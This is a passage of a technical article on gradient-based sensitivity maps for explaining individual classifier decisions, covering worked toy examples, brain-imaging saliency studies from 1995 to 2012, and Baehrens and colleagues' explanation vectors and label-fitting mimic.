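# Explaining single classifier decisions with sensitivity maps: the early work and the later debate over gradient-based saliency

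## What a sensitivity map is and which question it answers

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes, such as "tumour" or "no tumour". The input is a list of numbers called features, such as the brightness of every pixel in a scan or a patient's age and blood pressure. Most classifiers learn their rule from labelled examples, and the rule can involve millions of numbers, so inspecting it seldom shows why the classifier made a particular decision. A sensitivity map is an attempt to explain a single decision. It gives, for each feature, the derivative of the classifier's output with respect to that feature, i.e. how fast the output changes when that feature changes slightly and all the others stay fixed. Some maps leave out the sign of the derivative.

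If the features are pixels, one can arrange the derivatives as a picture with the same shape as the original image. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists seven names for such pictures, including "sensitivity map", "pixel attribution map" and "feature contribution", which have different literal meanings. "Saliency map" has been the usual name since 2013, when researchers first made such pictures for large image networks. It is also the name of something different, a model of which parts of a scene attract the human eye.

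### A classifier with two inputs

Take a classifier with only two features, a and b, and two classes, positive and negative. It first computes a class score, s = 2a − b, which can be any number. It then puts the score through the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The result is the class probability, the classifier's estimate that the input belongs to the positive class. (A network with many classes computes one score for each and converts them with a similar function, the softmax.)

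For the input a = 1, b = 0, the score is 2 and the probability p is about 0.88. The classifier outputs "positive" when p is above 0.5, which happens when 2a is larger than b. The line 2a = b, where p is 0.5, is the decision boundary.

The gradient is the list of derivatives with respect to the inputs. For the score, it is (2, −1), the coefficients of a and b in the formula. For the probability, the chain rule multiplies both numbers by the slope of the sigmoid, p(1 − p), which is about 0.105 at this input. The result, about (0.21, −0.105), is the sensitivity map of this decision. Raising a makes "positive" more likely, raising b makes it less likely, and a has twice the effect per unit.

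A derivative describes an infinitely small step. For a real step it is an approximation, and the approximation gets worse as the step gets longer:

| Change in a | Change in p by the gradient | Actual change in p |
|---|---|---|
| +0.01 | +0.002 | +0.002 |
| +0.1 | +0.021 | +0.019 |
| +1 | +0.210 | +0.101 |
| −1 | −0.210 | −0.381 |

Extrapolating from the gradient is accurate enough for most purposes over a step of 0.1, but not over a step of 1. For a step of 1 upward, it gives an impossible probability of 1.09, and for a step of 1 downward, it underestimates the fall by almost half.

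The map also depends on whether one differentiates the probability or the score. At a = 3, b = 0 the probability is 0.998 and its gradient is only about (0.005, −0.002), while the gradient of the score is still (2, −1). With two classes this choice changes only the map's overall size, because the ratio between the entries is the same for both outputs. With more classes even the ranking of the features can differ, because the probability of one class also depends on the scores of the others. The early work on explaining single decisions mostly used the probability, and the image work of 2013 used the score.

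Sensitivity maps are attractive partly because they take little computation. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 features, and changing each one slightly in turn would mean running the network 150,000 times. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that one forward and one backward pass through the network give all the derivatives together.

### One ranking for a whole data set

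Methods for ranking features existed long before sensitivity maps, but they ranked features over a whole data set. Feature selection dealt with data sets of tens or hundreds of thousands of variables. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) gave the field three aims, none of which has much to do with any particular case: better predictions, faster and cheaper predictors, and a better understanding of the process behind the data.

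A doctor treating one patient needs an explanation of the prediction for that patient. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a network that predicts outcomes such as death for patients in critical care. A global explanation gives age one score for all patients, while a local explanation scores age separately for each patient, so it can turn out to be decisive for one and irrelevant for another.

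*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2010) made the best-known early case for local explanations. It uses a toy problem in which one class fills a right-angled triangle and the other class surrounds it. Feature selection ranks both coordinates as equally important, which is correct for the data set as a whole. But along each of the two shorter sides, the class depends almost entirely on one coordinate, and both matter only at the corners and along the hypotenuse. A global ranking can also miss a feature whose effects cancel out. If raising a feature makes the positive class more likely in half the cases and less likely in the other half, its average effect can be zero, even though it may have decided every case.

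Their practical reason was drug discovery, where a chemist has to decide how to modify a particular compound. A list of features that are useful on average is of limited help with that decision. Baehrens and colleagues wrote that decision trees were the only existing method that could give reasons for individual cases. This is a bit overstated, since they themselves describe methods from 2008 that explained single predictions by leaving features out. But some of those methods required retraining the model for every set of omitted features, so there was room for a method that needed less computation.

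The two-input classifier is too simple to need a local explanation. Its score is linear, so a has twice the effect of b at every point, and a single global ranking gives the same information. Local explanations become useful for nonlinear classifiers, where that ratio changes from point to point.

### Units

How important a appears relative to b depends on the units. In these units, a appears to matter twice as much as b. Suppose a is a length in centimetres and someone records it in millimetres instead. The input a = 1 becomes a = 10, the classifier multiplies it by 0.2 instead of 2, and the score is still 2. The classifier makes the same decisions as before. But one unit of a is now a tenth as large, so the derivative of p with respect to a drops from 0.21 to 0.021. The derivative for b is still −0.105, so b now appears five times as important as a.

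The choice of unit also changes the advice one might take from the map about how to get a different answer from the classifier. With a in centimetres, the shortest route from the input to the decision boundary lowers a by 0.8 and raises b by 0.4, which suggests mostly reducing a. With a in millimetres, the shortest route lowers a by only 0.4 and raises b by about 1.9, which suggests increasing b and leaving a alone.

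*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of explanation methods in geoscience, points out that a sensitivity has units of output per unit of input. Even when the derivatives are correct, those for a length and a temperature have different units, so there is no neutral way to rank them.

The common fix is to normalise the features before training, so that each has the same spread in the training data. Baehrens and colleagues did this for their flower and molecule data. One unit then means one standard deviation, which is a sensible choice, but the ranking still depends on it. If a has a standard deviation of 0.2 centimetres and b has a standard deviation of 1, the normalised derivatives are 0.042 and −0.105, so b ranks above a. If a varied more in the training sample, it could rank first again. This is less of a problem for images, since the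 pixels of a grey image all have the same brightness scale.

### Change, contribution and relation to the class

People bring at least three questions to a sensitivity map:

- What small change to the input would alter the output?
- How much did each input contribute to the output?
- Which inputs are related to the class in the world?

By definition, a gradient measures how a classifier's output responds to small changes in its input. The cases from brain imaging, drug chemistry and image recognition depend on how far the gradient can also be used to infer how much each input feature contributed to the output, or to infer something about the world.

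*Trustworthy Machine Learning* defines the map by infinitesimal changes to each pixel independently of the others, and this definition has limits even for small changes. An image file with eight bits per channel can't change by an infinitesimal amount, and the smallest step it allows is only a coarse approximation of one. The assumption that pixels change independently is a bigger problem, for reasons explained below under the question about the world.

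Contribution is a different quantity because it is measured against a reference input, or baseline. With a = 0, b = 0 as the baseline, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.88. Since b is 0 in both inputs, the whole difference of 0.38 is due to a. The contribution of b is zero, although its derivative is half the size of the derivative for a. With a = 0, b = 1 as the baseline, the score rises from −1 to 2, and a accounts for 2 of those 3 points and b for 1. The low value of b now counts in favour of "positive". The gradient at a = 1, b = 0 is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on a baseline.

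Attribution methods divide the output, or its difference from a baseline output, among the inputs. Many require the parts to add up to the whole, a property called completeness. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that plain gradients lack this property. Attributions are also supposed to stay the same when an input's units change. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) gives the example of a temperature input, whose attribution should be identical in Celsius and Fahrenheit. A derivative can't satisfy this, because its value per degree Fahrenheit is always five ninths of its value per degree Celsius.

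Sensitivity and contribution can rank two inputs in opposite orders. The geoscience study shows this with the function sin(x) + cos(y) at the point where x and y are both 0. The derivative is 1 with respect to x and 0 with respect to y, so the output is sensitive only to x. Yet sin(0) is 0 and cos(0) is 1, so the whole output of 1 comes from the term with y. Contribution here means the value of each term. A method that measured contribution against a baseline of x = 0, y = 0 would have no difference to divide between the inputs, so the answer also depends on the reference. The study regards sensitivity and contribution as equally valuable. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) is more critical and calls plain gradients unsuitable for measuring the effects of individual features on a prediction. In its regression example, three features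 had linear effects, and the gradient gave each of them a relevance close to 1 whatever the feature's value, because the derivative of a straight line is constant. The criticism is fair only if the gradient is read as a contribution rather than a sensitivity.

The relation between an input and the class in the world is even further from what a sensitivity map measures, because it depends on how the data came about and not only on the classifier. Suppose that a is a sensor reading that combines a useful signal z with half of some electrical disturbance, and that b measures the disturbance alone. Then a = z + b/2, and the classifier's score 2a − b equals 2z, so the disturbance cancels. If the disturbance is unrelated to the class, b by itself carries no information about the class, but its entry in the sensitivity map is still −0.105.

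An input like b is a suppressor variable. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses a very similar case, with weights 1 and −1. Haufe and colleagues suggest a more realistic example, a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may use age to correct the reading. A doctor who sees "age" highlighted in the explanation could easily conclude that the disease is related to old age.

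The derivative of −0.105 correctly describes how the formula's score responds when b rises independently, that is, while a stays fixed. In the sensor example, that never happens. When the disturbance rises by 0.1, b rises by 0.1, a rises by 0.05, and the score doesn't change.

Even when a feature is related to the class, changing the feature may not change the class. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a genetic condition that affects behaviour. If a classifier predicts the condition from the behaviour, its output will change when the behaviour changes, but treating the behaviour doesn't change the genes.

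Whether this counts against sensitivity maps depends on what they are used for. Baehrens and colleagues state explicitly that local gradients explain the model, which may not have captured the true situation, and that their method explains wrong decisions as readily as right ones. By that standard, b belongs in the map because the classifier uses it and would be less accurate without it. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues for a stricter standard, under which a feature should count as important only if it has a real statistical dependency with the class. Haufe and colleagues go further, holding that the usual purposes of explanation, from checking a model against expert knowledge to discovering new associations, all presuppose such a dependency. That seems right for scientific discovery, but it is less clear for someone debugging a classifier,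 who may well want to know that the output changes with b whether or not b is statistically related to the class.

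## Brain-scan classifiers and the first maps, 1995 to 2012

Researchers who train classifiers on brain scans usually care more about the brain than about the classifier. If a network can detect from a scan whether someone was moving their fingers, the researchers want to know which parts of the brain the network relied on, because those parts are probably involved in the movement. Some of the first maps of what a neural network uses came from this field, made by a group in Copenhagen and its partners in Minneapolis.

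The early data came from positron emission tomography (PET), which measures brain activity indirectly. A PET scan is a three-dimensional image made of voxels, the counterpart of pixels. With a linear classifier, researchers can display the weight of each voxel as a picture of the brain. A nonlinear network has no single weight for each voxel, so it requires another kind of map.

Mørch, Hansen and colleagues (1997), in *Nonlinear versus Linear Models in Functional Neuroimaging*, explained why one might still want a nonlinear network. They used 240 PET scans of 30 people who were either resting or touching their thumb to each finger in turn. A linear classifier made fewer errors than a neural network when there were few training scans, but the network did better once there were more than about 60. The test scans came from the same 30 people, so the study didn't measure how well either classifier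 would do on a new person.

### The cost of removing a voxel

The first of these maps appeared in *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps* (Mørch, Kjems and colleagues, 1995), which trained networks on two sets of 64 scans, each from eight people scanned eight times. In one set, the people made rapid eye movements at eight levels of activity, and the network had to predict how frequent the movements were, which is a regression task. In the other set, each person rested for four scans and did the finger task for four, and the network had to tell the two states apart.

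The eye-movement scans had 34,863 voxels after masking, more than 500 for every training example. Mørch and colleagues used linear algebra to reduce each scan to at most 64 coordinates. This lost no information, because 64 scans span at most 64 dimensions, however many voxels they have. They then trained a small network with one hidden layer on these coordinates. Since each coordinate is a weighted sum of voxels, one can still treat the network's output as a function of the voxels.

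They defined the saliency of a voxel as the change in the training cost when that voxel is removed. The training cost measures the squared differences between the network's outputs and the correct answers over all the training scans. In principle, the calculation goes like this:

1. Train the network and record the cost.
2. Remove one voxel by setting it, in every scan, to its average over the training scans.
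3. Retrain the network and record the new cost.
4. Subtract the old cost from the new one.

For the eye-movement data, this would mean retraining the network 34,863 times. Mørch and colleagues avoided that with two approximations. First, they kept the trained weights, arguing that neighbouring voxels' signals are so highly correlated that losing one voxel among thousands should barely change the best weights. Second, they estimated the change in the cost function with a Taylor expansion, which needs only derivatives evaluated at the trained weights.

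The approach and the word "saliency" come from *Optimal Brain Damage*, a 1990 paper by Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla about pruning networks. It uses derivatives to estimate how much deleting a given weight would raise the training error. Mørch and colleagues did the same for inputs.

The estimate is easiest to follow for a single scan. Let e be the network's error (the correct answer minus the output), x the voxel's deviation from its average, and g the derivative of the output with respect to that voxel. Removing the voxel changes the output by about −xg, so the error becomes e + xg, and the squared error rises by

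2exg + (xg)².

Summing this over all the scans gives the saliency, up to the scaling of the cost. (The original formula uses the coordinates instead of the voxels, but is equivalent.) The two terms are the first- and second-order parts of the expansion. With tens of thousands of voxels, each one has very little effect on the output. If e is 0.5 and xg is 0.001, the first term is 0.001 and the second is a thousandth of that.

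Mørch and colleagues compared the estimates with the computed change in cost on three slices of the brain. The maps looked almost identical, and the second-order term made no visible difference. They also resampled one slice at nine resolutions and found that the approximation improved as the number of voxels grew. But they calculated the "true" change without retraining the network, so the comparison supports only the Taylor expansion. They argued that retraining would matter little but didn't test this.

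In the eye-movement task, the largest group of salient voxels was in the visual cortex, at the back of the brain. In the finger task, the map highlighted the primary sensory-motor cortex. Both locations are plausible, and two standard statistical methods had given similar results on the eye-movement data. This check is reassuring, although it can only confirm what neuroscientists already expected to find.

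Although it is called a saliency map, it differs from what that term usually meant after 2013. It is global, with one value per voxel for the whole set of 64 scans, and it measures the effect on the cost rather than on the output. The leading term of the formula multiplies the derivative of the output by the error, so a scan that the network predicts perfectly adds nothing to that term, even if the output for that scan depends heavily on the voxel. The map also does not show whether more activity in a voxel would raise or lower the output.

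### Derivatives of the output

Engineers were already using the derivative of the output itself. *Neural Networks Modeling for Yield Enhancement in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Zurada, 1994) reports on a project that modelled transistor production. An appended conference paper, by Zurada, Aleksander Malinowski and Ian Cloete, uses these derivatives to find inputs that a network does not need.

For a network with one hidden layer, the chain rule gives each derivative as a sum over the hidden units. Each unit contributes the product of the weight from the input to the unit, the slope of the unit's activation function, the weight from the unit to the output, and the slope at the output. Only the slopes change between examples, so each example has its own list of derivatives, which is a sensitivity map of a single decision. Zurada and his co-authors did not use these maps individually, because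 they wanted to delete an input for all examples at once.

They proposed three ways to summarise the derivatives over a training set: the mean-square average, the average absolute value, and the maximum. They used absolute values in the second because positive and negative derivatives could otherwise cancel out. With the maximum, an input that matters in only a few examples still scores high, but a few noisy examples can also make a useless input look important.

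Their first test was a network with four inputs, one of them irrelevant. The average sensitivities identified the irrelevant input, and removing it made the network train faster with no loss of accuracy. When they deleted a necessary input, the network could no longer learn the task. In a second test, with 20 inputs and noisy data, two inputs with a weak but real effect ranked below some that had no relation to the outputs. That error is tolerable when the aim is a smaller network, but it would be serious in a map of the brain.

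Kjems, Hansen and colleagues (2002) brought output derivatives to brain scans in *The Quantitative Evaluation of Functional Neuroimaging Experiments*, which presented the sensitivity map as a general method for extracting activation maps from statistical models. For each scan, the method takes the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, differentiates it with respect to every voxel, and squares the results. It averages these squares over the scans in each class and then over the classes, so the map is still global. The map is closer to the 1995 version than it looks, because the usual training loss for a probabilistic classifier is minus the logarithm of that probability.

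The logarithm affects which scans count most. *Visualization of nonlinear kernel models in neuroimaging by sensitivity maps* (Rasmussen, Madsen and colleagues, 2010) works out the formula for logistic regression, which puts a score through the sigmoid function to get a probability p. Each scan contributes the squared gradient of the score multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so with equal gradients the undecided scan counts about 25 times as much. The map therefore mostly describes what matters near the decision boundary.

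### Maps from two halves of the data

Researchers who don't know which voxels a classifier should use can still check whether its map stays the same when the data change. Strother, Anderson and colleagues (2002), in a companion paper to the one by Kjems and colleagues, proposed a framework for this called NPAIRS. It splits the subjects into two halves, trains a classifier on each, and calculates the correlation between the two maps. A correlation of 1 means that the two halves give the same pattern. The same splits can be used to measure accuracy, by testing each classifier on the half it wasn't trained on.

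A classifier's accuracy was a poor predictor of how reproducible its map would be. Rasmussen and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans of eight people tapping the fingers of their left or right hand. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Reproducibility of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 99.1% | 0.86 |
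| Logistic regression | 98.9% | 0.89 |
| Relevance vector machine | 98.0% | 0.44 |

All three classifiers compare a new scan with stored training scans. The relevance vector machine kept only three of these scans on average, while the support vector machine kept 64 of 80. A map that depends on three scans could easily change with different subjects, which may explain the low figure. Accuracy alone gave little reason to prefer one classifier over another.

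A reproducible map can still be wrong. If both classifiers rely on the same suppressor variables, these will show up in both maps, and the correlation between the maps can be high. A high correlation is therefore only a minimum requirement for trusting a map.

### Gradients with opposite signs

Squaring the derivatives prevents them from cancelling, but it also discards their direction. Suppose there are only two scans and three voxels, and the derivatives of the output are as follows:

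| | Voxel A | Voxel B | Voxel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative in scan 1 | +0.4 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Derivative in scan 2 | −0.4 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Signed average | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average of squares | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0 |

The signed average makes A look as irrelevant as C, although A has the largest effect in both scans. The average of squares ranks A first, but the 0.16 alone doesn't show whether the derivative was positive in both scans, negative in both, or one of each.

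This can only happen with a nonlinear classifier. Rasmussen and colleagues built an artificial example in which region C copied region A in one brain state and did the opposite in the other. The two regions together determined the state, though neither contained any information about it alone. A nonlinear support vector machine reached 90% accuracy, while a linear one got 50%, no better than guessing. A journal article by Rasmussen, Madsen and colleagues (2011), with the same title as their 2010 abstract, applied squared sensitivity maps to real fMRI scans of people looking at visual stimuli. Linear models again did worse for some ways of grouping the scans into classes.

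### The checkerboard experiment

In *Visualization of Nonlinear Classification Models in Neuroimaging* (2012), Rasmussen, Schmah and colleagues set out to recover the signs. Baehrens and colleagues' explanation vectors and Golland and colleagues' 2005 study of anatomical shapes had kept the signs by using a separate map for each case. With that approach, an experiment with hundreds of scans would produce hundreds of maps, but Rasmussen and colleagues wanted a handful that would represent them all.

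Six healthy people lay in an fMRI scanner while a flickering checkerboard appeared on the left half of a screen, the right half, both halves, or not at all. Each condition lasted 15 seconds, and the sequence of four ran 12 times. The researchers averaged the scans within each 15-second block and used all 75,257 voxels in a rough mask of the brain. Their classifier was a kernel Fisher discriminant, another nonlinear method that compares new scans with training scans.

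They gave the classifier two tasks with the same scans. In the first, each of the four conditions was its own class. In the second, "none" and "both" formed one class and "left" and "right" formed the other. The second task is an XOR ("exclusive or") problem, since the classifier has to detect whether exactly one half of the screen was active.

The right visual cortex processes the left half of the visual field. In a "none" scan, more signal there makes the scan look like "left", which moves the output towards the left/right class. In a "both" scan, less signal there makes the scan look like "right", which moves the output in the same direction. The derivative for a voxel in that region therefore tends to be positive in "none" scans and negative in "both" scans, although the two conditions have the same label.

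To keep such cases apart, Rasmussen and colleagues joined each scan to its gradient and reduced the result to two dimensions. They then fitted a mixture of Gaussians to these points, which gave each scan a probability of belonging to each cluster. The signed map for a cluster was the average of the gradients, weighted by these probabilities. Cross-validation indicated two clusters in each class.

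They trained on three people and tested on the other three, for all ten ways of splitting the group. On average, the classifiers gave the correct class a probability of 0.92 in the four-class task and 0.91 in the two-class task. The maps reproduced as follows:

| Map | Four classes | Two mixed classes |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradients, all scans | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Signed gradients, averaged by class | 0.69 to 0.80 | 0.36 |
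| Signed gradients, averaged by cluster | – | 0.53 to 0.61 |

Signed averages worked well with four fairly uniform classes. The map for turning "right" scans into "left" ones showed that the change required less signal in the left visual cortex and more in the right, as expected. With the mixed classes, reproducibility fell to 0.36. Rasmussen and colleagues cautiously attributed the drop to cancellation, and clustering recovered part of the loss.

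The squared maps were the most reproducible, but they looked much the same for both tasks. They showed that the visual cortex mattered without showing that the classifier used it differently when the labels changed. The comparison also slightly favours the squared maps, because the researchers had chosen the classifier's settings partly to make them reproducible.

The clusters matched the hidden conditions almost perfectly. In one cluster, "right" scans had an average weight of 0.986 and "left" scans 0.004, even though both had the same label. The cluster maps also resembled signed maps from the four-class task, so the method had recovered most of the information that the coarser labels left out. It's less clear how much the gradients helped find the clusters, because the clustering also used the scans themselves, and "left" and "right" scans already look different. The researchers called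 the study a proof of concept. They had mixed the classes on purpose, so they knew what structure to look for, and real data might not fall into such neat groups.

### Maps for individual participants

Later studies with deep networks again produced one map per scan. McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks* that such maps could help identify which activity to change in a given participant, for example with brain stimulation.

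They also criticised the usual neuroimaging practice of checking maps against activation patterns from other studies. Such a pattern describes a population and doesn't show where more activity would make the correct class less likely. Instead, they tested whether the map for a class matched how that class differed from the average of all classes, and whether the map for turning one class into another matched the difference between the two. They did this on artificial images with known patterns and on scans from the Human Connectome Project, where they had to estimate the patterns. This tests whether a map finds the information in the data, so even a perfectly accurate map could score poorly if the network used only part of that information.

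Map quality varied widely between models and methods, even when the models predicted about equally well. Reproducibility had varied in much the same way in the finger-tapping experiment. Training the models to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to their inputs improved the maps. On the real scans, deep networks trained this way gave better maps than several common methods, with no loss of accuracy.

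## Gradients of the class probability for single decisions, 2010

Baehrens and colleagues treated the gradient of each decision as the explanation of that decision, whereas the brain-imaging researchers had mostly condensed the gradients of many scans into a few maps. They called this gradient an explanation vector, since it has one entry per feature and therefore a length and a direction in the space of inputs. They also promised a method for any classifier, including those that output only a label and have no useful gradient. Such classifiers required an extra approximation, which causes most of the method's difficulties.

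### Two definitions with different signs

Definition 1 concerns an ideal classifier, the Bayes classifier, which always picks the class with the highest true probability. Let g(x₀) be its decision for the input x₀ and Y the true class. The explanation vector is the gradient of the probability that the true class differs from the decision:

ζ(x₀) = ∇P(Y ≠ g(x₀) | X = x), evaluated at x = x₀.

The label g(x₀) stays fixed while x varies. A positive entry means that raising the feature makes the assigned class less likely, so the vector points away from that class. If there are more than two classes, the definition groups the others together, so the vector shows how to leave the assigned class but not which class the input would enter.

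Definition 2 is for a trained classifier with two classes:

η(x₀) = ∇p(x), evaluated at x = x₀,

where p(x) is the class probability of the positive class. The map (0.21, −0.105) for the two-input classifier is an explanation vector of this kind. It points towards the positive class, whatever the decision was.

For the same trained classifier, the two definitions give equal vectors when the input is in the negative class, because the probability of the other class is then p. For an input in the positive class, the probability of the other class is 1 − p, whose gradient is −∇p, so the vectors have opposite signs. The two-input classifier assigns a = 1, b = 0 to the positive class, so Definition 1 gives (−0.21, 0.105). Both vectors contain the same information, but a reader who assumes the wrong definition will get the direction of each feature's influence wrong for every positive decision.

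Definition 1 also uses the true class probability, which is unknown in practice, whereas Definition 2 uses the model's estimate. Using the true probability doesn't get rid of suppressor variables. In the sensor example, the true class probability depends on the useful signal z = a − b/2, so its derivative with respect to b is generally non-zero, even though b alone carries no information about the class.

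### The triangle

Baehrens and colleagues illustrated Definition 2 with a Gaussian process classifier, which they trained on their triangle problem. This kind of classifier computes a score by comparing the input with every training point:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ).

Here the xᵢ are the training points, the αᵢ are learned weights, and k is a kernel, in this case a function that is large when two points are close together. The classifier also computes a variance v(x), which is larger where there are few training points nearby. The class probability is p = Φ(f/√(1 + v)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the sigmoid. With φ for the slope of that curve at the same point, the explanation vector is

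∇p = φ × [∇f/√(1 + v) − f∇v/(2(1 + v)^(3/2))].

It depends on how the score changes and also on how the classifier's uncertainty changes.

The explanation vectors show differences between the triangle's sides that a global ranking misses. They are almost horizontal near the middle of the vertical side and almost vertical near the horizontal side. They are longest at the boundary between the two classes.

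In one corner of the plot, far from the triangle, the vectors point away from it. This is because a Gaussian process classifier gives a probability of 0.5 where it has no training data. Moving an input from a region of confident negatives out beyond the data therefore raises p back towards 0.5, and the gradient correctly points that way. These vectors are so short that they are visible only in a plot that draws all vectors at equal length. That made the effect harmless for Baehrens and colleagues, who wanted to find the features with the largest derivatives, but it is more of a problem for someone who looks only at the direction.

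They also tried a linear kernel, which can't represent a triangle, and the vectors accurately reflected the wrong model. When they added two outliers to the data, the model curved to fit them. An outlier affects nearby gradients more than nearby predictions, so they suggested averaging the gradients over a small window.

### A mimic for classifiers without probabilities

A support vector machine outputs a score, not a probability, and the derivative of that score can point away from the positive examples. Suppose the score is the sum of a Gaussian bump of height 1 at x = +1 and an upside-down bump of the same size at x = −1, both with a width of 1. The score is about −0.60 at x = −2 and −0.14 at x = −3, so moving left from −2 to −3 raises the score even though it takes the input further from the positive examples. The score rises because the bumps fade with distance, which brings it back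 toward zero.

A 1999 method by John Platt converts such scores to probabilities with a fitted sigmoid. Baehrens and colleagues mention it in a footnote and present their own method as more general. Platt's method wouldn't solve this problem, because a probability that rises with the score has a gradient pointing in the same direction as the score's.

Their solution uses only the classifier's labels. They fit a second, differentiable classifier to those labels and take the gradients from this mimic:

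1. Run the original classifier on the training points and record the labels it gives, including the wrong ones.
2. Place a Gaussian bump of width σ on every training point.
3. At any input, estimate the probability of a class as the total height of the bumps from that class divided by the total height of all bumps. Statisticians call this a Parzen window estimate.
4. Choose the σ for which the mimic's labels disagree least often with those of the original classifier.
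5. For the decision to explain, differentiate the estimated probability that the class differs from the original classifier's label.

The last step uses the original classifier's label, so the vector points away from the class that classifier chose, even where the mimic would have chosen another.

Definition 3 is the formula for this gradient. Let z be the input to explain and kᵢ the height at z of the bump from training point xᵢ. Let B be the total height of the bumps from the assigned class, and A the total height of the bumps from all other classes. Then

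ζ̂(z) = [A Σ kᵢ(z − xᵢ) − B Σ kᵢ(z − xᵢ)] / [σ²(A + B)²],

where the first sum runs over the training points of the assigned class and the second over those of the other classes.

The formula becomes much easier to read with two kernel-weighted means, in which a training point counts in proportion to kᵢ, so that points close to z count most. Let m_same be the mean of the points in the assigned class and m_other the mean of all the others. The first sum equals B(z − m_same), and the second equals A(z − m_other). Substituting these gives AB(m_other − m_same) in the numerator, because z cancels. If p now stands for A/(A + B), the estimated probability of the other classes, the result is

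ζ̂(z) = p(1 − p)/σ² × (m_other − m_same).

So the vector points from the local centre of the assigned class to the local centre of the others. The factor p(1 − p), which is the slope of the sigmoid from the two-input classifier, makes the vector short where the mimic is nearly certain.

### The width of the bumps

Suppose there is one training point at −1 and one at +1, with different labels, and a query at −0.5 with the same label as the point at −1. Each class has only one training point, so the difference between the means is 1 − (−1) = 2 for any σ. With σ = 1, the bumps have heights of 0.88 and 0.32 at the query, so the probability of the other label is p = 0.27, p(1 − p) = 0.197, and the gradient is about 0.39. With σ = 0.25, the bump from the far point is almost zero at the query, so p is about one in nine million and the gradient is about 0.000004.

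| σ | p at the query | Gradient at the query | Gradient at the boundary (x = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0000001 | 0.000004 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.14 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.125 |

All four mimics put the boundary at 0, so they agree on the label of every input. The rule for choosing σ counts disagreements about labels, so it cannot distinguish between these mimics, even though their gradients at the query vary by a factor of about 100,000. With more training points, different widths usually produce some different labels, which narrows the choice. But labels still provide little information about how steeply the probability should change between the classes, which is what a gradient measures.

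With several features, the width also affects the vector's direction. With a narrow bump, the nearest point of each class dominates that class's mean, so the vector reflects only a few examples. A very wide bump gives all training points nearly equal weight, so the two means are close to the overall class means and all the vectors lie along nearly the same line.

Baehrens and colleagues fitted mimics of different widths to a support vector machine with curved class boundaries. The mimic that best matched the support vector machine's labels had a width of 0.00069, and its vectors were zero everywhere except at the boundaries. With a width of 0.1, vectors inside each region pointed towards the other class. With a width of 1, the vectors had only two directions, one for each class, and some pointed the wrong way.

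They acknowledged that the narrowest mimic resembled the support vector machine most closely but thought that a larger width might be more useful in practice. That is sensible advice, but it sacrifices some fidelity to the classifier for a readable explanation. As the width increases, the explanation shifts from describing what happens at the boundary itself to describing where the other class lies in general. Anyone who publishes such a map should therefore report σ and ideally show the map for more than one value.

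Unlike a direct gradient, the mimic also relies on the labelled points coming from the same distribution as the inputs to explain. If the data have drifted since training, the mimic's gradients may be wrong, while the original classifier's gradients, if it has any, are still exact.

### Three species of iris

The first real data set contains the petal and sepal lengths and widths of 150 iris flowers from three species. Statisticians have used it since 1936. Baehrens and colleagues made *Iris versicolor* one class and combined *Iris setosa* and *Iris virginica* into the other. They split the flowers at random into 100 for training and 50 for testing, and normalised the four features.

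Their classifier was k-nearest neighbours with k = 4, which labels a flower by a vote among the four most similar training flowers. The vote changes only in jumps, when a different flower enters the group of four, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and the method needs a mimic. The classifier made three mistakes on the training flowers and four on the test flowers, a test error rate of 8%. The best mimic had a width of 0.26, about a quarter of a standard deviation of each feature, and an error of 3%.

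*Setosa* and *virginica* flowers had the same label, and their explanation vectors pointed towards *versicolor* from opposite sides. Larger petals would move a *setosa* flower towards *versicolor*, because *setosa* petals are smaller, but would move a *virginica* flower further away, because its petals are already larger. A signed average over the class would partly cancel these opposite effects, as it did in the checkerboard experiment when the researchers mixed two conditions in one class.

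Baehrens and colleagues summarised the result as a difference in petal area, which is roughly length times width. The vectors have separate entries for the two measurements, so "area" is an interpretation. The sepals mattered too, but less. The paper calls these "new conclusions" about the flowers, which overstates their novelty for such a well-studied data set. The example works better as a demonstration of the method.

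It also shows that the lengths of these vectors must be interpreted carefully. *Setosa* flowers are separated from *versicolor* flowers by much more than 0.26 standard deviations, so the factor p(1 − p) must be tiny for a typical *setosa* flower, and the vector extremely short. The vector's direction is informative, but comparing its length with that of a *virginica* vector would mostly show which species lies closer to *versicolor*.

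### Classifiers that agree on every label

Baehrens and colleagues asked whether their framework explains different models differently. With Definition 2 it does, because the gradient comes directly from the model. With the mimic, though, two classifiers that agree on all labels get identical explanations. They mentioned this without much concern, but it's a significant limitation.

Suppose the training data consist of the points (−1, −1) and (1, 1). Classifier A uses only the first coordinate and outputs "positive" when it is above zero. Classifier B does the same with the second coordinate. The classifiers agree on the label of each training point and of the query (−0.5, −0.5), so they get the same mimic. With σ = 1, the mimic's gradient at the query is (0.21, 0.21). The explanation therefore gives the two coordinates equal importance, although each classifier uses only one of them.

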